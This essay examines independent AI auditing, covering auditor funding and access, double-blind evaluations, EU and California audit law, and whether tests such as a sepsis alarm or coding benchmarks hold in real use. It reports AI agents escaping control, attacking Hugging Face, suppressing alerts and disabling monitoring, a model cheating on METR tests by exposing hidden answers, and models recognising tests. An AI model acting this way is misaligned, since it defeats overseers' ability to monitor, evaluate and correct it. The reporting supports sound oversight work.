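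California's lawsuit is a better test of what publicity can lead to. On 16 November 2026 the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, which he called the predictable result of a culture that puts growth before safety, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He sued under California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, both much older than SB 53. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the state wants a judge to make OpenAI monitor its agents and secure its test environments. The state also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the practices the state objects to.

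Much of the evidence in California's complaint against OpenAI comes from the company itself. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports the complaint's claim that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Attorney General Bonta also cites an October report in which OpenAI said agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. He also argues that OpenAI's public promises about safety were deceptive. So a safety document can have legal consequences even where no audit law applies, because a state can sue a company for misleading the public.

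No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI replies that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found. The case also does not show that an outside audit would have prevented the attack. METR investigated only after the attack. An evaluator inside the company in June might have noticed that the test environment was insecure, or missed it as OpenAI's staff did.

Other developers could also learn from the lawsuit what some New York employers seem to have learned, that a frank document helps the people suing them. Whether developers benefit from candour depends on the size of the penalties. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, although the surrendered profits could be far larger. Hiding 80 incidents that SB 53 required a company to report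 could cost it up to $80 million. Developers therefore have a strong reason to report incidents, but only those that meet the law's narrow definition. A legislator who wants both honest reports and consequences could widen the definition and keep the penalty for concealing an incident well above the penalty for the incident itself.

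## Who audits, who pays and what the auditor may see

A frank audit report can expose a company to a lawsuit, yet the company usually picks the auditor, pays the fee and decides what the auditor may look at. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, on what evaluators tell her: "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". She wonders what they avoid saying to keep their access.

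### When the audited company is the customer

Other industries have long had this problem. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that sold bonds could shop around for a favourable rating. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) write that Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron, the energy company whose accounts it was auditing, and ignored signs of fraud.

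Letting developers shop around for an auditor can distort the results even if every auditor is honest. Suppose a model has a dangerous flaw and any competent auditor has a 70% chance of finding it. If an outsider assigns one auditor, the model passes 30% of the time. But if the developer can get preliminary opinions from three auditors and hire the most favourable, the model passes 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³), assuming the auditors' misses are independent. Readers can't tell from the published report which way the auditor was chosen.

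An auditor can depend on a company without taking its money. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Miles Brundage founded, refuses cash from frontier developers and their executives but accepts free use of their models, according to MINT Research. It can't examine an unreleased model unless the developer agrees. Rif Saurous of the non-profit evaluator METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs, CalMatters reports. Koivula and Tlaie add that some assessors used to work for AI companies and still own shares in them, and that others may hope for a job there later.

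The best evidence that these incentives matter comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with industrial plants that were required to have their emissions audited. Under the existing system, plants chose and paid their auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some plants, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had some of their readings rechecked. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants then cut their pollution.

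The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show whether assignment, payment or rechecking had the largest effect. Chimney smoke is also easier to remeasure than a model's tendency to deceive. But the study shows that changing who picks and pays the auditor can change both the auditor's report and the company's conduct.

### Four alternatives

People have proposed several ways to loosen the tie between auditor and company.

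| Arrangement | Who picks the auditor | Who pays | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary commission | The company | The company | The company hires the most lenient auditor |
| Pooled fund | The fund | Developers together, perhaps with donors | Developers gain influence over the fund or stop contributing |
| Assignment by the state | Officials | The company or the state | Companies lobby the officials, or officials match auditors badly |
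| Public evaluator | The government | Taxpayers | The agency can't hire enough experts, or a new government closes it |
| Regulatory market | The company, from a licensed list | The company | Licensed firms compete by being easy to satisfy |

Koivula and Tlaie favour the pooled fund. They suggest that each leading company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million by their estimate. An independent non-profit would select and pay the assessors, and limit how long they could work with the same company. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that a moderate audit costs $1 million, so even the smallest contribution would pay for about ten. Anthropic has endorsed pooled funding, according to Jefferson Public Radio. However, a company could withdraw its money after a damaging report unless a law made the contribution compulsory.

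Brundage has suggested a simpler rule, under which "auditees can pay but not select". The state could apply this rule by assigning auditors, which would stop companies from shopping around, though an assigned auditor would still need a legal right of entry. Using a public evaluator would also remove the fee. Britain and Singapore already have government institutes that test AI models, but such institutes have mostly relied on developers for access. A country trying to attract AI companies may also be reluctant to embarrass them.

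The most ambitious proposal, in *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026), would create a new industry to address two weaknesses in current regulation. Legislators can't turn legal goals into technical requirements fast enough, and when they leave the job to industry standards bodies, nobody who answers to voters decides how much risk or discrimination is acceptable.

Under Hadfield and Clark's proposal, the government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions or no unjustified disparity in hiring. Private regulators apply for a licence by showing that their methods achieve that outcome. Companies must buy regulation from one of these firms, which can set rules, monitor its customers and penalise violations. The government audits the private regulators. A firm that regulates banks might build software to sample their transactions automatically, and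 Hadfield and Clark expect competition to produce better tools of this kind than a government department would. The same firm could seek licences in several countries, even if the required outcomes differed.

Clark works for Anthropic, which would be a customer in such a market. The plan lets customers choose their regulator, so a company could switch to the most lenient one. Hadfield and Clark answer that the government would check each regulator's results and take action against any that missed the target.

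That answer works much better for present harms than for catastrophic risk. A government can check a private regulator of hiring software within months by looking at who got the jobs. But suppose a careless private regulator approves ten frontier models, each with a 1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe. There is a 60% chance (0.99⁵⁰) that nothing happens in the first five years, in which case the regulator's record would look as good as a careful competitor's. The government would have to judge the regulator's methods instead, for example by planting a fault in a test model and seeing whether the regulator found it. Hadfield and Clark accept that regulatory markets won't suit every circumstance.

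### Queries, internals and documents

A well-chosen, well-paid auditor can still miss a problem if the company shows her too little. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between black-box, white-box and outside-the-box access.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it could show about a hiring tool | What it could show about a frontier model |
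|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only (black-box) | Answers to her own inputs | Different results for similar applicants | Dangerous answers that ordinary questioning brings out |
| Model internals (white-box) | The model's weights and the calculations it makes as it runs | Which details of an application lower the score | Abilities the model usually refuses to use |
| Documents and staff (outside-the-box) | Training data, code, internal test results, interviews | Whose careers the tool learned from | Whether staff saw warning signs, and what they did about them |

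An auditor who can only query a model can prove that a fault exists by finding one example, but if she finds none, she may simply have asked the wrong questions. Access to the internals lets her search more efficiently. She can calculate which small changes to an input would push the model toward a forbidden answer, instead of guessing. She can also train the model a little further on examples of a dangerous task. If it quickly becomes good at the task, it probably already had the ability, hidden by its safeguards.

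Documents help an auditor decide where to look. The record of an internal test that the system did badly on may save her weeks of work, and a description of the training data may explain an error that she could otherwise only measure.

Developers worry that giving auditors wider access will expose their secrets. Casper and colleagues reply that an auditor can run her own code on the developer's computers, or work in a secure room under a contract that penalizes leaks, without taking the weights away. They also want every audit report to state what access the auditor had.

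Outsiders can often make queries without asking anyone, as in the Gender Shades audit, which is an advantage over the other two. Researchers who study present harms can therefore do a good deal with queries and a right to test. For people who fear a deceptive model, the most useful evidence may be in the developer's files.

Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, wants access to the training process. According to MINT Research, Apollo argued in July 2026 that a model might start scheming midway through training and learn to hide it before the final version. Apollo proposed three tiers of access. The first would let assessors test saved versions of the model from different points in training. The second would add the data and tasks used in training, and the third would add a record of what staff noticed and how they responded. Apollo expects these assessments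 to delay developers less than a test before release, because they can run alongside training.

Apollo has tried the first tier on saved versions of an OpenAI model. In one scenario about breaking a promise, a late version sided with the grader over the developer's preferences 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier version. So this behaviour can grow during training. The worse behaviour was still visible in the later version, so the result isn't an example of what Apollo fears most.

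### A test that Google could not read

Even query access has a security problem. If an auditor sends her test questions through a developer's service, the developer could keep them and train its next model on the answers. That model would then score well on the test without being any safer. The auditor could avoid this by running the model on her own computer, but she would need the weights, which almost no developer will hand over.

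In August 2026 Google DeepMind and several partners announced a way around this. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, describe a test of a small Gemini model in which Google couldn't see the questions and the evaluators couldn't see the weights. It depended on an enclave, a sealed part of a computer that keeps its contents hidden even from the machine's owner. The test went roughly like this:

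1. Each side submitted its code, and both had to approve it before anything could run.
2. The hardware produced a cryptographic statement of what code the enclave held, so that neither side could quietly swap it.
3. The encrypted weights and questions went into the enclave, and the model answered there.
4. Only the evaluator could decrypt the answers and grade them.

AVERI ran one test with unpublished questions from MLCommons, which develops AI benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran another with its own unpublished questions. *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, an account by OpenMined, the non-profit that wrote the software, confirms that Google couldn't see the questions or the answers. The earlier trial with Anthropic used only public material.

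Both sides' code contained trade secrets, so the designers let each side black out small sections but restricted what the hidden code could do. An evaluator can still know that a section she can't read has no way to send her questions out over the network.

The pilot fell short of this design. According to MINT Research, Google kept some of its own code in the system, and AVERI accepted that it couldn't inspect or restrict all of it. Google's services also signed and checked the statement of what the enclave contained. AVERI therefore still had to trust Google on some points, although the test was designed to make trust unnecessary. The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, was small enough to run on a single processor, while the largest models need many. The encryption slowed the computer by less than 5%, and most of the cost came from legal agreements and code review.

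AVERI gave Google a confidential report and nobody published a score, so the public learned that the method works but not whether the model is safe. The method protects both sides' secrets but does not widen the auditor's access. The auditor can still only put questions to the model, and needs the developer's consent to begin.

### What OpenAI let outsiders see

The most important outside inquiry of 2026 came after OpenAI lost control of its agents in July and they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, look into what the agents had done. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three had two days on site at first, and that OpenAI later invited them back twice, for six days in all.

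The investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement and reliability they rated well below a human researcher's. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' findings were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The finer points of the investigators' reconstruction therefore warrant some caution.

Their terms of reference were a bigger limitation. According to MINT Research, the scope they had agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose in training and what could be done about it. OpenAI reported that complex cheating had increased during a training run behind the model responsible, and that training had then reinforced it. This was probably the most valuable finding of the affair for anyone worried about loss of control, and outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's account of it.

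Still, the public learned much more than it would have without the inquiry, which OpenAI didn't have to allow. Tomek Korbak, OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, credits the investigators with revealing the scale of the incident.

OpenAI dismissed Korbak at the start of October, along with two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak says the company told him verbally that it dismissed him for how he had communicated with METR, and gave no details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job", he wrote in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces. Korbak believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says he heard he had been talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking trade secrets,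 which he denies.

OpenAI denies that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns. In a statement printed in full in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), it says that an investigation found the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that there was more to the matter than their letter described. It has published no evidence for this, and outsiders cannot judge who is right. The three may have broken a reasonable rule, or OpenAI may have enforced a rule against people whose work it disliked.

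KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports Balesni's fear that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to cut its ties with METR. OpenAI instead signed an agreement with METR the next month, but the firings could still harm future audits. Whatever the real reason for the dismissals, an engineer who knows that a monitor is sometimes switched off now has to consider whether he might be fired for telling an auditor. A written rule on what staff may tell auditors would protect both him and the company's secrets.

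The November agreements are OpenAI's attempt to put outside access on a regular footing. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* covers protocols for a secure workplace on site, disputes, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. These are the right subjects. Critics object mostly to how much control the company keeps. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, describes the terms like this:

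| Assessor | What it may see | What OpenAI decides |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Selected models and records, during four months inside the company | Which staff it may interview, and what to withhold for technical, security or trade-secret reasons |
| METR | "Agreed access" | A scope narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce | Approved models, safety documents and researchers | Which ones to approve |
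| Goodfire | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | How much that phrase covers |

In September, Sam Altman promised outsiders access like an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes OpenAI's pilot as much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise, but thinks people should be glad that OpenAI is admitting credible evaluators at all, since nobody was forcing it to.

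Some of the restrictions are easy to defend. An assessor who studies gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests doesn't need its chip records, and an outsider with unrestricted access to the building would be an obvious target for spies. Letting the company choose the interviewees is harder to justify, because an auditor mostly wants to hear from people the company wouldn't have picked, such as the engineer who knows about the monitor.

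More than 200 researchers and evaluators called for stronger terms in a September letter. According to Jefferson Public Radio, they want several evaluation groups to have the same access as a company's own safety staff and full control over what they publish, and they want conflicts of interest disclosed. Under OpenAI's arrangement, each group has different access, so two groups might disagree only because they saw different things. ITPro reports that the main audience for Goodfire's work is OpenAI's own researchers, which makes Goodfire closer to a consultant than an auditor, though it will also publish findings.

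### Compulsory audits in Europe

The longest-running compulsory audits of algorithms are the yearly audits required by Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must undergo these audits and pay for them. The duty began in 2023 for the first group of platforms, whose reports came out in late 2024. The audits cover areas such as content moderation, advertising and recommendation systems, so they mostly concern present harms.

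The law lets the platform choose its auditor, with some restrictions. For a year before and after the audit, the auditor can't sell the platform other services connected with what it examines. It also can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row or take a fee that depends on the result. Most of the first contracts went to large accounting and consulting firms. EY audited Google and Meta, KPMG audited TikTok and FTI Consulting audited X. Wikipedia used Holistic AI, a smaller company that specialises in algorithms.

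In the first round of audits, several platforms received a negative overall opinion from auditors they had chosen and paid. This is evidence that paid auditors don't always approve their clients. But a negative opinion is less serious than it sounds, because failing a single obligation is enough to produce one, and the platform then only has to explain how it will respond.

*Taming the Few* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2021) warned before the law passed that auditors might come to depend on a few very rich customers. Another weakness is that the law uses vague words such as "diligent" and "timely", and its detailed rules have the platform tell the auditor which benchmarks it used to judge its own compliance. The auditor can reject those benchmarks, but accepting them is easier. The public also gets the reports late and with confidential parts removed. It first saw the platforms' 2023 risk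 assessments, and the audits of them, more than a year after the platforms wrote the assessments.

The audits have not been the main source of penalties either. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million over misleading verification badges, a poor advertising archive and obstacles to researchers. The Commission can demand documents itself, so it didn't need to wait for an audit. It had opened the investigation two years earlier, before any audit had come out.

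Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology argues that companies that commission an audit only because the law requires it are likely to do the minimum, which makes it harder for the auditor to persuade anyone inside to make deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan, by contrast, argues that strong legal requirements prevent companies from testing for show. Europe's experience partly supports both views. The audit requirement there produced critical reports that platforms would probably not have published by choice, but its vague standards let the platforms do little about them.

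### What California has enacted and what it is considering

California has gone further than any other American state in regulating auditors. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that regulate them. Mondaq summarises both.

AB 1405 requires anyone who checks whether a company's AI controls meet state law to register with the state from 2029. Auditors may not review their own earlier work, or assign anyone who was responsible for the same matter at the company within the past 12 months. They must turn down a job if a financial or other interest could reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. The ordinary fee presumably doesn't count as such an interest, since otherwise few commercial audits could take place. Each report must describe the audit's limits and the fixes needed, and the auditor must keep it for at least ten years. An auditor who breaks the rules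 can lose its registration.

These rules cover audits for both discrimination and catastrophic risk, provided a state law requires the controls the auditor checks. They may not cover voluntary work such as the assessments at OpenAI, which mostly examine what models do rather than whether the company complies with a statute.

SB 813 adds an optional higher rank of auditor. The state will recognise some auditors as independent verification organisations if they show expertise in assessing AI risks. These organisations must report annually on their methods and on any funding that bears on their independence. A California State Assembly analysis called them "super-auditors", able to judge whether a system goes beyond minimum compliance.

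Under an earlier version of SB 813, a court would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if one of these bodies had certified its model, and the injured person would have had to prove otherwise, according to the legislative history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Legislators dropped this presumption, and Mondaq reports that under the final law an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from a model. Developers can still choose their verifier, so the presumption would have let them shop for legal protection. A certificate now protects them less, though some courts may still give it too much weight.

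Neither law requires anyone to be audited. Nine days after signing them, Newsom issued an executive order that moved the deadlines for preparatory work earlier. The new deadlines are 1 May 2027 for the criteria that verification organisations must meet and 1 December 2027 for key work on the registry, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026). In the order, Newsom also asked for advice on placing verifiers inside laboratories and on a "kill switch" for dangerous models. A bill he vetoed two years earlier had included some of these measures, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

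The advice came in a November report called *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. Its proposals have no legal force unless the legislature acts on them.

| Subject | Existing law | November proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Who may audit | Registered auditors from 2029; recognition as a verification organisation is optional | Verification organisations with a licence that the state can revoke |
| Duty to have an audit | None in AB 1405 or SB 813 | Independent testing during training, development and deployment |
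| Choice of auditor | The company | The state should consider assigning auditors |
| Standards | Developers write their own safety frameworks | The state sets minimum standards, and verifiers turn them into tests |
| Findings | AB 1405 sets the contents of a report | State regulators receive them unredacted |
| Reporting critical incidents | Usually 15 days | 48 hours, and more kinds of incident |
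| Emergency shutdown | No state power | Officials may order one at once |

According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control to order a shutdown. The order would take effect immediately, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the danger and lift the order once the danger had passed. An auditor's worst finding could therefore lead to a shutdown, which neither the European audits nor OpenAI's agreements provide for.

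The plan closely resembles a regulatory market in which a state official chooses the regulator. The resemblance reflects the role of Hadfield, whom the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists among the four expert advisers. Assignment by the state would remove the weakest part of her original design, but also much of the competition that she and Clark rely on to improve the tools. The state could keep some of that competition by sending more work to the verifiers that found the most planted faults.

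CalMatters reports that California might fund public computing power with a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay auditors. This could work against the other proposals. If a developer could choose between a cheap audit and a thorough one, a proportional surcharge would add more to the price of the thorough one. A levy on revenue or computing power would raise the same money without that effect.

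The November report deals only with catastrophic risk. It leaves out discrimination, lost jobs and harm to children's mental health, though its co-authors argue that a system of qualified auditors for catastrophic risk will make it easier to test models for other harms later. Researchers of present harms have argued the reverse, that having inspectors for hiring software would be the best way to prepare for a catastrophe. Training in how to resist a customer's pressure would be useful for both kinds of audit. But an auditor who can detect sabotage in a model's code does not necessarily know how a landlord uses a tenant's score, and California does not yet have a plan to pay for both kinds of audit.

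## Whether test results hold outside the test

Even an independent auditor with full access can only report what her tests measure. Researchers of present harms distrust many AI tests because a product that does well on its seller's data can do much worse with one hospital's patients or one employer's applicants. Researchers of catastrophic risk worry that a capable model may have been trained on the test questions, exploit flaws in the scoring, or detect that it is being tested.

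A test has construct validity if it measures what people use it to measure. Suppose a company claims that its hiring software picks good workers because it picks the same applicants as experienced managers did. That test measures agreement with the managers. If the managers were poor or prejudiced judges, a high score means that the software repeats their errors or prejudices.

A test has ecological validity if its result holds in real use. Suppose a frontier model never tries to switch off its monitor in 100 short simulations of office work. The simulations may measure sabotage well and still poorly predict what the model does over several days on the developer's own servers, with access to real passwords.

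Both kinds of failure occur in both fields. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to guard against them and to choose their own metrics instead of confirming results on the company's preferred ones.

### The sepsis alarm

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells record-keeping software to American hospitals, released a program that scores each patient's risk of sepsis several times an hour and alerts staff when the score is high. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

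Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC, or area under the curve, is the chance that the program gives a patient who develops sepsis a higher score than one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the program on about 38,000 stays at their own hospital and found an AUC of 0.63. Out of every 1,000 stays, about 66 involved sepsis. The alarm went off in about 181 stays, but only 22 of these involved sepsis, and it missed the other 44 sepsis cases.

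The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports the researchers' explanation that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The program therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognised. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the study. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides defined sepsis and its onset differently, which makes this mostly a failure of construct validity.

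*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested that explanation on 77,582 stays at the same hospital. The AUC was 0.87 with every score up to discharge and 0.62 with only the scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. Also excluding scores from after doctors had begun to test for sepsis or treat it lowered the AUC to 0.47, slightly worse than chance. The program has less data to work with early in a stay, which may explain part of the drop, but an alarm is of little use if it mainly goes off after the doctor has acted.

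*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside evaluations found values from 0.47 to 0.83, so Epic's figure held up at some hospitals. It didn't hold up in the two public emergency departments in Houston that Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) studied in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*. There the alarm caught 14.7% of cases within its six-hour window, with a median warning time of zero minutes. The researchers suspect that it did badly partly because the patients, 59% Hispanic and 26% Black, were unlike those Epic had used to build it. That is plausible, but they didn't compare its accuracy between groups.

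Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using its own patients' records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it during 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. They found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the developer's figures were about right. The new version also outperformed the old one at every site. But when the researchers set it to catch 60% of cases, between 74% and 87% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. They did not measure whether the alarm saved lives.

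### What pooled and old data can hide

The alarm score needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases differed widely across the four health systems. It was 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory in Atlanta. If the Michigan hospital had copied Emory's setting, it would have missed more cases without knowing it. Wong and colleagues also compared results by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found no group for which the program did much worse than expected from that group's sepsis rate. The program might therefore have passed a standard bias audit despite the differences between hospitals.

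A pooled score can also be better than the score for the group with most of the cases. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the new version at nine hospitals in one American health system. Its AUC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department, who accounted for most of the sepsis cases. This is probably because 68% of all visits were by people the emergency department sent home, and the model can easily give them lower scores than patients with sepsis.

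The results also depended on the definition of sepsis. Dutta and colleagues tested the same program on the same patients under three official definitions and got overall AUCs of 0.94, 0.89 and 0.85. A seller could publish the highest figure without saying anything false.

A hiring audit that pools data from several employers can miss discrimination at one of them. Suppose ten employers use the same tool, and each has 100 male and 100 female applicants. At nine employers, the tool selects 40% of both men and women. At the tenth, it selects 40% of the men and 20% of the women. Across all ten, it selects 40% of the men and 38% of the women, which gives an adverse impact ratio of 0.95, far above the usual warning level of 0.8. The ratio at the tenth employer is 0.5, but the pooled audit would not support a discrimination claim by a woman rejected there. Even an audit of the tenth employer's own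 applicants would not cover new ones if it later started recruiting in another city.

Pooling does not always do this much damage. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* describes a hospital where some warning signs of sepsis, such as low blood pressure, stood out in particular departments but not in the pooled data. Machine learning models still performed more steadily across the departments than simple scoring rules. An auditor has to look at sites separately to know how much damage pooling does, and small sites may have too few cases for a reliable answer.

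### Three readings of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the length of task the model could complete half the time. METR (2026) reports that the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task it hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the contents of the hidden tests. In another it extracted concealed source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts.

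| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

Counting cheating as failure shows how long a task the model can finish within the rules, which is what an honest customer wants to know. Counting it as success shows how often the model gets a passing mark by any means, which may matter to someone worried about loss of control, since extracting concealed code takes skill. But being able to break into a marking system doesn't necessarily mean the model can do 270 hours of engineering.

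Excluding the cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. All three readings also depend on METR having spotted the cheating, and METR thinks the wording of its instructions may have affected how often it happened.

METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers robust. It concluded that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. This was a reasonable judgement, but it made an outside evaluation rely partly on the developer's own results. METR warns against treating the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI had a legal right to block conclusions that drew on confidential information. METR says it changed none of its conclusions after OpenAI's review.

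### Faulty coding tests

A test can also misgrade an honest answer. In SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard test of programming ability, a model must fix 500 real faults in open-source software, and hidden tests determine whether each repair passes. OpenAI published it in 2024 after experts reviewed 1,699 problems, with three people checking each one, and removed the bad ones.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of its models had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests required a specific function name that wasn't in the instructions, and others checked for features nobody had asked for. If all 82 were impossible to solve fairly, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The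 best models had already reached 80.9%.

Models had also seen some of the answers. OpenAI examined three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and each could reproduce original repairs or exact details of certain problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The faulty tests lowered models' scores and the leaked answers raised them. Because nobody knows how far these errors offset each other, nobody can work out a model's real ability from its total score.

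OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the replacement's 731 public tasks are also broken. The best model passed 80.3% of the 731 tasks, so by that estimate, the broken tasks it passed make up at least a tenth of the set. Some of the broken tasks had tests that accepted incomplete work.

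The two communities have reason to worry about different errors. A score that is too high hurts customers who buy a poor program. A score that is too low is more dangerous when a developer uses it to decide that a model needs no special safeguards. OpenAI says it uses such evaluations for safety decisions, so it had good reason to publish faults in a test it had created.

### Models that recognise a test

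Some models now detect signs that they are being tested and may behave differently as a result. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam wrote of such models that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in situations where they believe nobody is watching, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (September 2026).

Volkswagen's diesel cars are an older example of the problem. Their software detected the official emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. Researchers uncovered the difference by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. Volkswagen's engineers programmed this behavior, but an AI model may learn it in training without anyone intending it.

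Even many clean trials can't rule out dangerous behaviour if the model behaves well because it recognises that it's being tested. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also have caught something worse. If a later model showed far fewer faults, METR might become more worried, since the model could have learned to hide them. Outsiders could tell improvement from concealment only with deep access to the developer's systems, whereas a hospital doesn't have to consider concealment when its sepsis alarm improves.

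The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science led by Yoshua Bengio, concludes that tests before release don't reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is "very difficult to make sure that these results actually tell us much" about settings other than the one tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that people haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI effectively. She added that each step from a model to a system, and from a system to several agents working together, adds sources of variation.

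Lack of time makes it harder to tell whether test results hold outside the test. NPR reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' knowledge of biology, had agreed to five business days of testing OpenAI's Astra model before its release but got four. According to a standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

The tests still have some value, because a developer that stopped testing would know even less about its models. Mallen thinks there is fairly strong evidence that current models, when they cheat, aren't pursuing a long-term goal beyond the task. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, who also chairs an industry group of evaluators, calls evaluation results some of the best evidence available about safety. Both work for organisations that evaluate AI.

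### Which remedies help whom

Auditors can make results more reliable in several ways, though the same remedy may do different work for a hospital and a frontier developer.

| Remedy | For a sepsis alarm or hiring tool | For a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Blind tests | Send matched applications that the employer can't tell from real ones | Use questions the developer has never seen |
| Monitoring after release | Compare results at each site and for each group | Watch customers' use and the developer's own use |
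| Incident data | Learn of failures that nobody thought to test for | Learn from near misses, before a serious case |
| Tests of the whole system | Include the staff who act on the score | Include the tools, memory and safeguards around the model |
| Expiry dates | Retest after a new version, a new cut-off or a change in patients | Retest after the model gains a tool or loses a safeguard |

Blind tests, such as Google's double-blind pilot, help both communities guard against developers who train on the questions. A model may still detect that it is being tested, so the auditor also needs test conditions that closely match real work, or evidence from real work.

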